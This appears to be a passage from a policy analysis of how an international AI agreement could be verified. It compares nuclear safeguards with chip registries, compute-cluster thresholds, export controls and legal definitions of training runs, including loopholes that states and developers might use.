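The same text deals with manufacturers that make chips to other companies' designs and may not know how the chips will perform. Such a manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS recognises, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A treaty could borrow the transistor limit, since a factory can estimate the number of transistors from the chip's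 area without learning what the chip is for.

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on chip sales to China without changing the 3A090 definition. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review but is still a 3A090 chip, much as uranium concentrate is nuclear material but isn't subject to the full safeguards procedures. Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance, which it may do by testing a sample it chooses. Treaty inspectors could check declared scores in the same way.

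The latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies, and gives chip manufacturers fewer ways to rebut the presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns the TPP or density thresholds.

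### Accounting for chips one at a time

Once a definition settles which chips are covered, inspectors can account for them as individual items. Unlike uranium powder or gas, chips can be counted, so inspectors don't have to allow for measurement error, and the number in the racks should exactly match the number in the register. If it doesn't, inspectors can use the register to identify the missing chips by serial number.

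A registry might track each chip from manufacture to destruction. The manufacturer would assign a serial number and record the chip's model, TPP and first owner. The seller and the buyer would both report each sale, giving the registry two accounts of the transfer, as the IAEA receives when yellowcake crosses a border. The owner would report where the chip is installed and any later move, including for repair. At the end of the chip's life, the owner would file a destruction certificate and the registry would close the record.

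Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips on the register and has secretly sent 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. For the same chance, they would need to pick about 300 if 100 chips were missing, and about 2,600 if 10 were missing. Sampling can therefore detect large diversions with few checks, but small ones require many more. The inspectors must draw the serial numbers from the register, because checking only the chips they find on the racks would never reveal a missing one.

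An operator who wanted to cheat this system would falsify the chips' identities. It could move the label from a working H100 to a broken one, or certify that it had destroyed a chip it had sold. A false destruction certificate would give the loss an innocent explanation, just as hiding stolen uranium in the "material unaccounted for" does. To guard against false certificates, inspectors could watch the destruction or insist on seeing the remains.

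Labelling chips is a harder problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia already fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 at manufacture, which would make it possible to verify a chip's identity electronically. The paper also mentions identifying chips by tiny physical irregularities in the silicon, but says this needs more research.

### Who could run a registry

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. She judged the equivalents on technical difficulty, whether they need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt them, and how soon they could start. A public database of news, patents and shipping records scored high, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting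 by AI companies scored in the middle.

The closest nuclear equivalent to a chip registry is the physical inventory listing, in which a facility itemises all its material by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec's version for AI is a hardware inventory report. A developer or data-centre operator would list its chips, host processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems, and submit the list confidentially to a central authority.

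Krawec calls the report "conceptually sound" but rates its feasibility as low, because no body exists that could compel a company to file it. That is a fair description of the present, but it shouldn't discourage a treaty drafter much, because the treaty would create that body. Her list goes further than chip accounting requires. Cooling equipment can help inspectors judge whether a building holds more chips than its owner declared, but it doesn't need a serial number in an international register.

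*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness, is more encouraging. It puts chip registries in its "near-term" category, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Analysts can already use customs data to look for suspicious trade routes. Software that checks a chip's location is also near-term. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. By contrast, on-chip meters that count the chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

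Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar view of newly made chips. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements they compare include a registry of chip locations. They argue that tracking new chips is feasible because production is so concentrated. TSMC also dominates the packaging that AI chips need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the factories concerned. The paper assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, all of which would arise if governments tried to halt TSMC's production.

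Both papers discuss a narrow range of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry for "state-of-the-art" chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider AI accelerators, the specialised chips found in data centres, and leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs) to later research. Their favourable findings therefore do not extend to every chip that can train a model.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

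States need a reason to join a registry, and Belfield proposes access to the chips themselves. His Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would restrict only large exports, and an international AI agency would judge which states comply with its safeguards. A state that later came into compliance could start buying in those quantities.

He sets out four phases. In the first, manufacturers and sellers report every chip transfer to a registry, which could begin with six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second adds a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and random audits to check the records. The third requires security features on the chips, possibly including location checks and a mechanism that disables a chip unless it keeps receiving authorisation. Members withhold chips from states outside the agency's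 safeguards only in the fourth phase.

Belfield deliberately keeps the scope small. He and his earlier co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. He concedes that the plan would encourage smuggling and domestic substitutes, that it would divide states into haves and have-nots as the NPT does, and that China might see it as hostile. On the last point, he replies that export controls already deny China these chips and that his agreement would offer a way to regain access.

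That answer was stronger when he wrote it in 2024. Since January 2026, China has been able to buy H200-class chips if Washington approves the licence. The conditions cover supply, customer screening and testing, but not international inspection. Each sale reduces the leverage that Belfield's bargain depends on.

### Chips sold before the agreement

Old chips matter to an inspection agreement until they wear out, because inspectors need to know whether a state can reach some fixed level of danger. An H100 bought in 2023 performs as many operations per second today as it did then, and better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Belfield argues that states cannot easily stockpile chips, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. That is true for a company racing to build the best model, but a state could still reach that level of danger with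 older chips.

Nobody has a complete list of the world's advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, but it would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

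A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, because these need about 10 megawatts of power and large, visible cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and that a government trying to hide its chips might conceal a larger site.

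Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state submits an initial report of all the nuclear material it already has. An AI agreement could likewise require each state to declare its existing chips by a deadline, and inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. They would detect a missing shipment of 50,000 chips much more easily than a few hundred missing chips that had passed through several resellers.

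Drafters could also attach duties to later events involving existing chips, such as a change of use. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if their use changes. This only works if somebody knows that the chips are there.

### Consumer graphics cards

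The definition's threshold of 4,800 TPP can also cover gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, performs up to about 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of roughly 5,280. Three of these cards have about the same TPP as one H100, but they are a poor substitute for it. Each has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and they lack the fast direct links that let data-centre chips work together.

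If the formula alone determines which chips are covered, the registry has to track consumer GPUs in private homes, but exempting them under the design-purpose test would let an operator fill a warehouse with exempt hardware. Training a large model in such a warehouse would be inefficient today because the links between the GPUs are poor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication between chips to make consumer GPUs more useful.

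A workable compromise would exempt single cards but require retailers to report bulk sales and owners to register once their cards together exceeded some total TPP. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets its monitoring limit at sixteen H100-equivalents, which would be about 48 of these cards. The safeguards would then no longer really attach to the chip, since whether a card was covered would depend on the total TPP of its owner's cards.

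### What a complete count leaves open

A perfect registry would limit how much computation a state could perform undetected, though it would not show what the chips compute. A state with 100 H100s running at full theoretical speed for 90 days could perform at most about 8 × 10^23 operations. If the agreement prohibits training runs above 10^25, inspectors can tell from the count alone that this state could not complete one in that time, without looking at what it runs. With 10,000 H100s the ceiling is about 8 × 10^25, and with a million it is 8 × 10^27, so the count cannot rule out a prohibited run by either owner. Chip accounting therefore gives the most reassurance about the states with the fewest chips, and almost none about the United States and China.

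American export controls have come up against the same limit. A Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could rent time on them in another country, and no chip had to move. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to circumvent the controls. Chips now need a licence if they are destined for a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. Linked data centres count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s, and dividing it by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives 758. BIS still uses the chip formula, but it now applies it to a site's combined capacity and considers who the customers are.

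## Attaching the mandate to compute clusters

Any rule that adds up the chips at a site has to define the site. Nuclear safeguards attach to material rather than to buildings, but they still define a "facility". Paragraph 106 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* lists seven kinds of installation that always count: reactors, critical facilities (experimental assemblies that sustain a chain reaction at very low power), conversion plants, fuel fabrication plants, reprocessing plants, enrichment plants and separate storage installations. It also includes any other location where people customarily use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material.

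### The effective kilogram and the small user

The effective kilogram is a unit that weights nuclear material by its importance for weapons. One effective kilogram equals 1 kilogram of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium.

States must give the IAEA much more information about facilities than about smaller users. For a facility, the state describes the layout, capacity, flow of material and accounting procedures, and inspectors may visit to check the description. For material outside facilities, the state gives the user's name and address, the material's location, and a general account of how it is used and tracked. Inspectors may make only one routine inspection a year at a location whose stock and annual throughput are both no more than five effective kilograms. A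 store holding only the 20 tonnes of natural uranium from the earlier example would contain two effective kilograms, so it would be a facility with at most one routine inspection a year.

A user below the one-kilogram threshold still has duties, because safeguards apply to the material wherever it is unless the Agency has exempted it. An agreement that attaches to clusters largely does not cover chips that do not form a cluster, so its drafter has to set the threshold more carefully.

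### The covered chip cluster

The most detailed published definition of an AI site is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025. The paper defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The chips must also be in the same place, have links between separate machines that together carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or be networked to work on a task together. Each state would have to keep all its covered clusters in declared facilities that are open to monitoring.

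Scher and colleagues measure clusters mainly by computing capacity because they consider operations per second the most relevant feature of a chip. They add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in a cluster and set the limit at 253,184, which is 16 times the TPP of one H100.

The memory limit is there to prevent training runs spread over many small groups of chips. In such a run, each group usually has to hold a copy of the model or a large part of it, so a group with little memory can only help to train a small model. The two limits affect different chips very differently, as Nvidia's published specifications show:

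| Chip | Memory per chip | Approximate number at the capacity limit | Approximate number at the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 13 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 24 GB | 48 | 53 |

A capacity limit alone would let an operator keep about 107 H20s, the chip Nvidia designed to fit under the American export thresholds. The memory limit reduces that to 13. It also means 16 H200s are a covered cluster while 16 H100s are not, although the two chips perform arithmetic at the same speed.

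The three kinds of connection also cover different chips. Co-location covers chips that nobody has yet wired together, which makes sense because an operator could connect machines in one building quickly and without anyone outside noticing. The bandwidth test adds chips in separate buildings joined by fast links. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so people with a few graphics cards at home would not form a cluster by accident. The last test covers chips that work on a task together over slower links.

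The definition gives examples of covered clusters: a single GB200 NVL72 (an Nvidia rack of 72 chips), three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. Two eight-chip H100 servers are not covered, because they contain 16 chips and the limit is "greater than" 16. A GB200 NVL72 has the capacity of roughly 180 H100s, so with current hardware a covered cluster can be a small part of one rack. The examples would have legal force because they are in the treaty text. The IAEA (2002), however, explains many of its terms in a glossary that, according to its foreword, has "no legal status" and cannot settle disputes about definitions.

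A drafter who borrows this definition should fix two problems in its wording. First, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit could include all the chips a company owns in a country, even if they are unconnected and spread across a hundred offices, which would make the connection test pointless. Second, the definition lacks the word "customarily", which in nuclear safeguards keeps one unusual delivery from turning a place into a facility. Without it, three boxed H100 servers stored overnight in a courier's warehouse would count as a cluster, because they are physically co-located and exceed the limit. The drafter could cover such shipments under the draft's rules on transfers and reserve the cluster definition for places where people install chips.

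### Why sixteen

The limit of 16 follows mainly from how long a cluster of that size would need for a forbidden training run. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half of that in practice, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. The calculation is:

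16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, the owner of an undeclared cluster could reach 10^22 and break the approval rule in 7.3 days, but would have to run it without interruption for 731 days to reach 10^24 and break the ban. The authors accept the first risk because they think models of that size have so far been harmless.

The same calculation gives a drafter a way to derive the cluster limit from any limit on training. If an unmonitored cluster should need at least two years to reach the forbidden amount, the largest cluster that can go unmonitored is:

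number of H100-equivalents = forbidden FLOP ÷ (6.2 × 10^22)

The divisor is the number of operations one H100 performs in two years under these assumptions. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would allow a cluster limit of about 160 chips, a ban at 10^26 about 1,600, and a ban at 10^27 about 16,000. A cluster limit therefore needs to be based on a training limit, and negotiators who settle the two separately could easily choose inconsistent limits.

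The choice of two years assumes that something such as an informant, a hardware failure or a change of plan would interrupt a secret run within that time. It also assumes that the cluster works alone. Ten clusters of 16 chips that cooperated efficiently would need only 73 days, although under the draft they would then count as one cluster, which the state would have to declare.

### What outsiders can find

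A limit is only useful if someone can find the clusters that exceed it. The next table combines Scher and colleagues' times and views on detection with a rough estimate of power use. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s, including their servers, draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads bring that to roughly 1.5 kilowatts.

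| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues on finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 2.8 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 1.2 days | Probably possible for intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 150 kW | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 24 kW | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

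Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, some 39,000 times what 16 H100s need. An American house with an ordinary 200-amp, 240-volt supply can draw 48 kilowatts, which is more than enough to run a cluster at the 16-H100 limit. Looking for substations or transmission lines therefore won't reveal a cluster of that size.

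Large sites are easier to check partly because there are few candidates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. The number has surely grown, but inspectors could still visit every one. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. A state determined to hide a large site would still have some options. For example, the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to power 100,000 H100s without a connection to the public grid.

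For small clusters, the evidence has to come from sales records, compulsory reporting and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites also leave fewer of these traces, because they employ fewer people and attract less publicity. They call the size at which a control stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and compare it for monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. But if the agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors only have to search for chips that existed when it began. A state that joined with a few thousand hidden H100s could keep them, but it could not add more unnoticed.

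The inspected state holds much of the evidence about small clusters. Its officials can demand sales records and search buildings, while foreign inspectors would see samples of those records and depend on the state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could deliberately undermine its own search. Yet they rate sales records as "very useful" to international inspectors for clusters of 100 and 16 chips, and only "somewhat useful" to the domestic authorities, who would have all the records. This difference is hard to explain, and a drafter should not rely on the higher rating.

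The treaty's timetable also shows how hard it would be to cover small clusters. The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate and declare every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. In the appendix on implementation, clusters above 10,000 chips are expected to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but those between 16 and 100 have two years. If the appendix is right, most states would unintentionally break the treaty in its first year. The commentary mentions staged deadlines as an alternative, but warns that they would give states more time to hide chips. A drafter who chooses a low size threshold should write the stages into the agreement.

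### Shared buildings, mixed hardware and scattered jobs

In many data centres, one company supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. If ten tenants each install one eight-chip H100 server, the building holds 80 H100s, five times the limit, although each tenant is below it. Under the co-location test, the 80 chips form one covered cluster, and the landlord may be the only one who knows it exists. The agreement should therefore require whoever runs the building to report the total. If the agreement counted each owner's chips separately, a company could avoid coverage by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.

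The tenants may object that inspectors would learn about their business from a visit prompted by someone else's servers. Nuclear safeguards have a partial solution. A state can ask the IAEA to draw a separate material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that inspectors account for what enters and leaves it. Drafters could similarly make the building the declared site and treat each tenant's locked cage as a separate accounting area inside it.

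Cloud providers own their machines and rent out time on them. A provider with 50,000 chips might divide them among a thousand customers in the morning and assign most of them to one customer in the evening. The cluster itself stays the same, which makes it easy to register, but its entry would not show who was using it. A treaty could also count capacity by customer, as the November 2026 American export rule does, but the duty would then depend on each customer's use of the cluster, and inspectors would need the provider's billing records as well as its floor plan.

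Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster that exceeds the limit and that someone could configure to train or run AI models, without separating AI chips from other advanced chips. Their examples therefore include every supercomputer, even one that a weather service uses only for forecasts. They calculate a cluster's capacity by adding up the scores of its chips. This is simple but overstates what a mixture of old and new chips can do together, because when a job is divided evenly among unequal chips, the fast ones sit idle until the slow ones finish. The definition refers to "effective" computing capacity, and deleting "effective" would remove an owner's grounds for arguing that a mixed cluster has less capacity than the sum suggests.

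The draft also asks states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers, because the other machines make it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. It acknowledges that companies often mix the two today and that separating them may cause more trouble than it saves. For a large commercial site, it would probably be less burdensome to count all the machines and let inspectors ask about the unrelated ones.

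A job that runs across several sites is the hardest case for the definition. If the sites are all large, the agreement covers each of them anyway, and the only question is whether to treat them as one cluster or several. The IAEA may already combine material balance areas at distinct sites into one for its own accounts, where this is consistent with its verification needs. The difficulty arises when each site is below the limit, because the cluster then exists only while the job runs and can't be detected from any one building.

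A developer could spread a training run over several cloud providers so that no part of it reaches a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with "structuring" in finance, where a money launderer divides a large payment into small ones that banks do not have to report. According to the paper, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, but it remains unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs. The paper warns that if they do, frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade.

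*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, discusses four responses to distributed training. A cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough. If not, states could lower the size limit, though tracking would become harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that suggest distributed training, although a competent adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for it directly. The last two responses involve surveillance of communications, which goes well beyond counting chips and which many states would find harder to accept.

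Nuclear drafters dealt with a simpler version of the problem by adding small amounts together. States must notify the IAEA of exports above one effective kilogram, and also of smaller shipments to the same country that together exceed that amount within three months. A cluster agreement could similarly add up the chips that one owner or customer controls across all sites over a fixed period. The draft on superintelligence forbids states to break up clusters to evade the definition, but inspectors would have to show why the owner had moved the chips, whereas a rule on totals would only require them to add up the chips.

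### A low limit or a high one

With a low limit, inspectors would enter many places that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which is more than almost any hobbyist would spend, but a university department, a hospital group or a start-up could afford them. Under the draft's implementation plan, owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 chips would have to move them into larger monitored facilities and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because cloud customers already work that way, but it might be a greater burden for a hospital that keeps its chips on site to protect patient records.

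In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for inspecting only large operations. They think that covering uses of thousands of AI chips for several months is enough to set rules for frontier development without intruding on smaller users. They also see a narrow scope as protection against abuse, since verification can expose secrets and concentrate power in the hands of those who run it. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so even a high threshold for inspection would quickly cover the majority of them.

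Even with a high limit, inspectors still have to look for smaller groups of chips. For Baker and colleagues, verification includes checking that nobody has hidden data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" that could be used to break the rules. To rule out such collections, inspectors need some information about chips below the limit, even if they never visit them.

States have previously limited a ban to what they could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were difficult to detect. The treaty was verifiable, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. A cluster limit of 10,000 chips, chosen because satellites can find sites of that size, could likewise leave the dangerous activity legal if the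 real concern was smaller runs. A cluster just below the limit would pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for banned runs in the draft, in little more than a day. By the two-year rule, the limit is equivalent to a ban on runs above about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, some 600 times the draft's threshold.

The limit should therefore depend on the agreement's purpose. If states want to oversee the few companies at the frontier, a limit in the thousands of chips would cover their sites, and outsiders would have a fair chance of finding any that a state failed to declare. If states want to stop everyone from training models above 10^24 FLOP, the limit has to be close to 16 chips, and they would have to rely on sales records and informants for confidence about the smallest clusters. They could make this lower limit less burdensome by treating small owners as nuclear safeguards treat small users. The owner of 20 or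 50 chips would file a name, an address and a description of what the chips are for, while design information and regular inspections would be required only from a few hundred or a few thousand chips upward.

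## Attaching the mandate to training runs

Scher and colleagues derived their 16-chip limit from a limit on training. They worry about chips because someone could use chips for a large training run, so an agreement might attach to the run directly.

A training run is an activity, so inspectors can't seal it or find it in a warehouse. The developer can declare it beforehand, and inspectors can watch it while it lasts and check the records afterwards, when the chips are being used for something else. The closest precedent in arms control is therefore a limit on nuclear tests rather than safeguards on nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. Seismometers in other countries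 can detect an underground explosion, but a training run only draws power and gives off heat, as any other use of the same chips does. Inspectors need a declaration to start from and a way to test whether it is true.

### Three legal definitions

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights through gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Its examples include pre-training (the first, long run on general data), fine-tuning (later training on selected data), reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked) and large searches for the best training settings.

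Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP carry no obligations. Above that, the state must report the run to the agreement's technical body before it begins, with an estimate of its total FLOP and access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve it in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, though the technical body can make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. For "post-training", meaning any training after a model's pre-training, the ban begins at 10^23 FLOP. Unauthorised development that breaks these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent. Nuclear safeguards use the phrase "for purposes unknown" to similar effect.

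Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. According to Recital 112, developers can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold because they allocate computing resources before training starts.

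California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, attaches its duties to the developer. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. These developers must publish safety information about their models and report critical safety incidents. The same 10^26 figure appeared in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

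| | Draft treaty | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^22 for approval, 10^24 for the ban, 10^23 for the ban on post-training | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| The duty attaches to | The run | The model and its provider | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | A separate run with its own limit | Part of the total | Part of the total |
| Generating synthetic data | Outside the definition of a run | Part of the total | Not mentioned |

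The thresholds differ widely because the texts have different purposes. The draft treaty bans training runs starting at a hundredth of the size at which California requires safety information. A drafter who copies a threshold from one of these texts should check what happens to a developer who exceeds it.

The texts also differ on what counts as an operation. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a developer could leave out arithmetic on whole numbers, which SB 53 includes. The draft treaty uses the higher of the number of operations performed and their equivalent in 16-bit operations. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits counts as 1.2 × 10^24 and is banned. The same number of operations at 8 bits counts as 6 × 10^23 and needs only approval. The draft doesn't define equivalence, so an annex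 would have to.

### What counts as one run

Modern developers rarely produce a model in a single computation. Suppose a developer does the following work on one model:

| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| An existing model writes synthetic training data | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^23 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^23 |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^23 |
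| Total | 11.3 × 10^23 |

If all three texts had a threshold of 10^24, they would treat this model differently. Recital 111 of the European text counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which brings the total to 1.13 × 10^24, over the threshold. The Californian text counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data, so the total is 9.8 × 10^23, just under the threshold. The draft treaty applies to each run separately, and no run reaches the limit that applies to it.

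The draft's definitions (Article II) and training limits (Article IV) include no rule for adding separate runs together. This may not matter much between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, since inspectors see every run and can refuse the next one, but they see no runs below 10^22. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^21, save the weights, and describe further training as a new run. Inspectors might reply that it was all one computational process, but the agreement should settle this in advance. The draft already has a rule against splitting clusters to evade its limits, and it needs a similar rule for runs.

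The draft's post-training limit also covers more than it was meant to. According to the commentary, the limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement, of which 50 to 100 had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of their weights are public, so nobody can stop people using them, but states could stop large modifications. The legal text applies the limit to all post-training. A developer who pre-trained a new model with 10^23 FLOP and then spent 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning would exceed the post-training limit, even though the total is less than a third of what the draft allows for pre-training alone.

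Merging models raises a similar problem. A developer can average the weights of two models with almost no computation, and averaging probably isn't something that "optimizes" a model. To cover merging, an agreement could give every model a running total that includes the computation spent on each model it was made from. If two models share a base that took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and each then received another 10^23, the merged model's total would be 10^24, counting the base once.

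### How much fine-tuning should count

Counting the computation used in every later modification towards a model's total would be simple, but it would cover much harmless work. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the cost of pre-training, and that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. They propose ignoring fine-tuning unless it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training computation, whether in one round or several combined.

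Their figure comes from measurements of how a model's error falls as computation grows. In the data they use, error is proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.15, and it varies by about 1 per cent from one run to another. A developer therefore needs a reduction of about 2 per cent to be confident that a model has really improved. The computation has to grow by this factor:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

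That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15. For a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning would start to count at 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore add 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 3 per cent above a threshold of 10^26 without legally crossing it.

A 3 per cent overshoot is tolerable, but the formula has a more serious weakness because it assumes that extra computation goes on more of the same general training. The paper cites a case in which a different training method greatly improved performance using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation. Its estimate of how much computation fine-tuning typically takes also dates from 2023, before developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily to make models reason at length. A treaty would do better to count all later training in the total and exempt jobs below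 a fixed size from reporting, as the draft does with its 10^22 threshold.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could have taken a model well below that threshold, trained it past the threshold, and avoided the rule by calling the extra training fine-tuning. SB 53 closed this gap by including later training in the total.

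### The large model that nobody releases

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's performance with far less computation than it would need to learn from ordinary data.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could use distillation to get around a compute threshold. The developer trains a teacher above the threshold, which they call an "incognito" model because it is never put on the market, and uses it to produce a student below the threshold, which it then sells. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer might train an unreleased teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and release a student trained with 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. Recital 111 would count the computation the teacher used to generate data for the student, but it does not clearly count the computation used to train the teacher.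 Pistillo and Villalobos think whether this works depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

An agreement that attaches to training runs is stronger here than one that attaches to products. The draft treaty requires the developer to report the teacher's training before it starts, whether or not it releases the model, and bans training a teacher with more than 10^24 FLOP. SB 53 also applies once a developer has begun training, even before a release.

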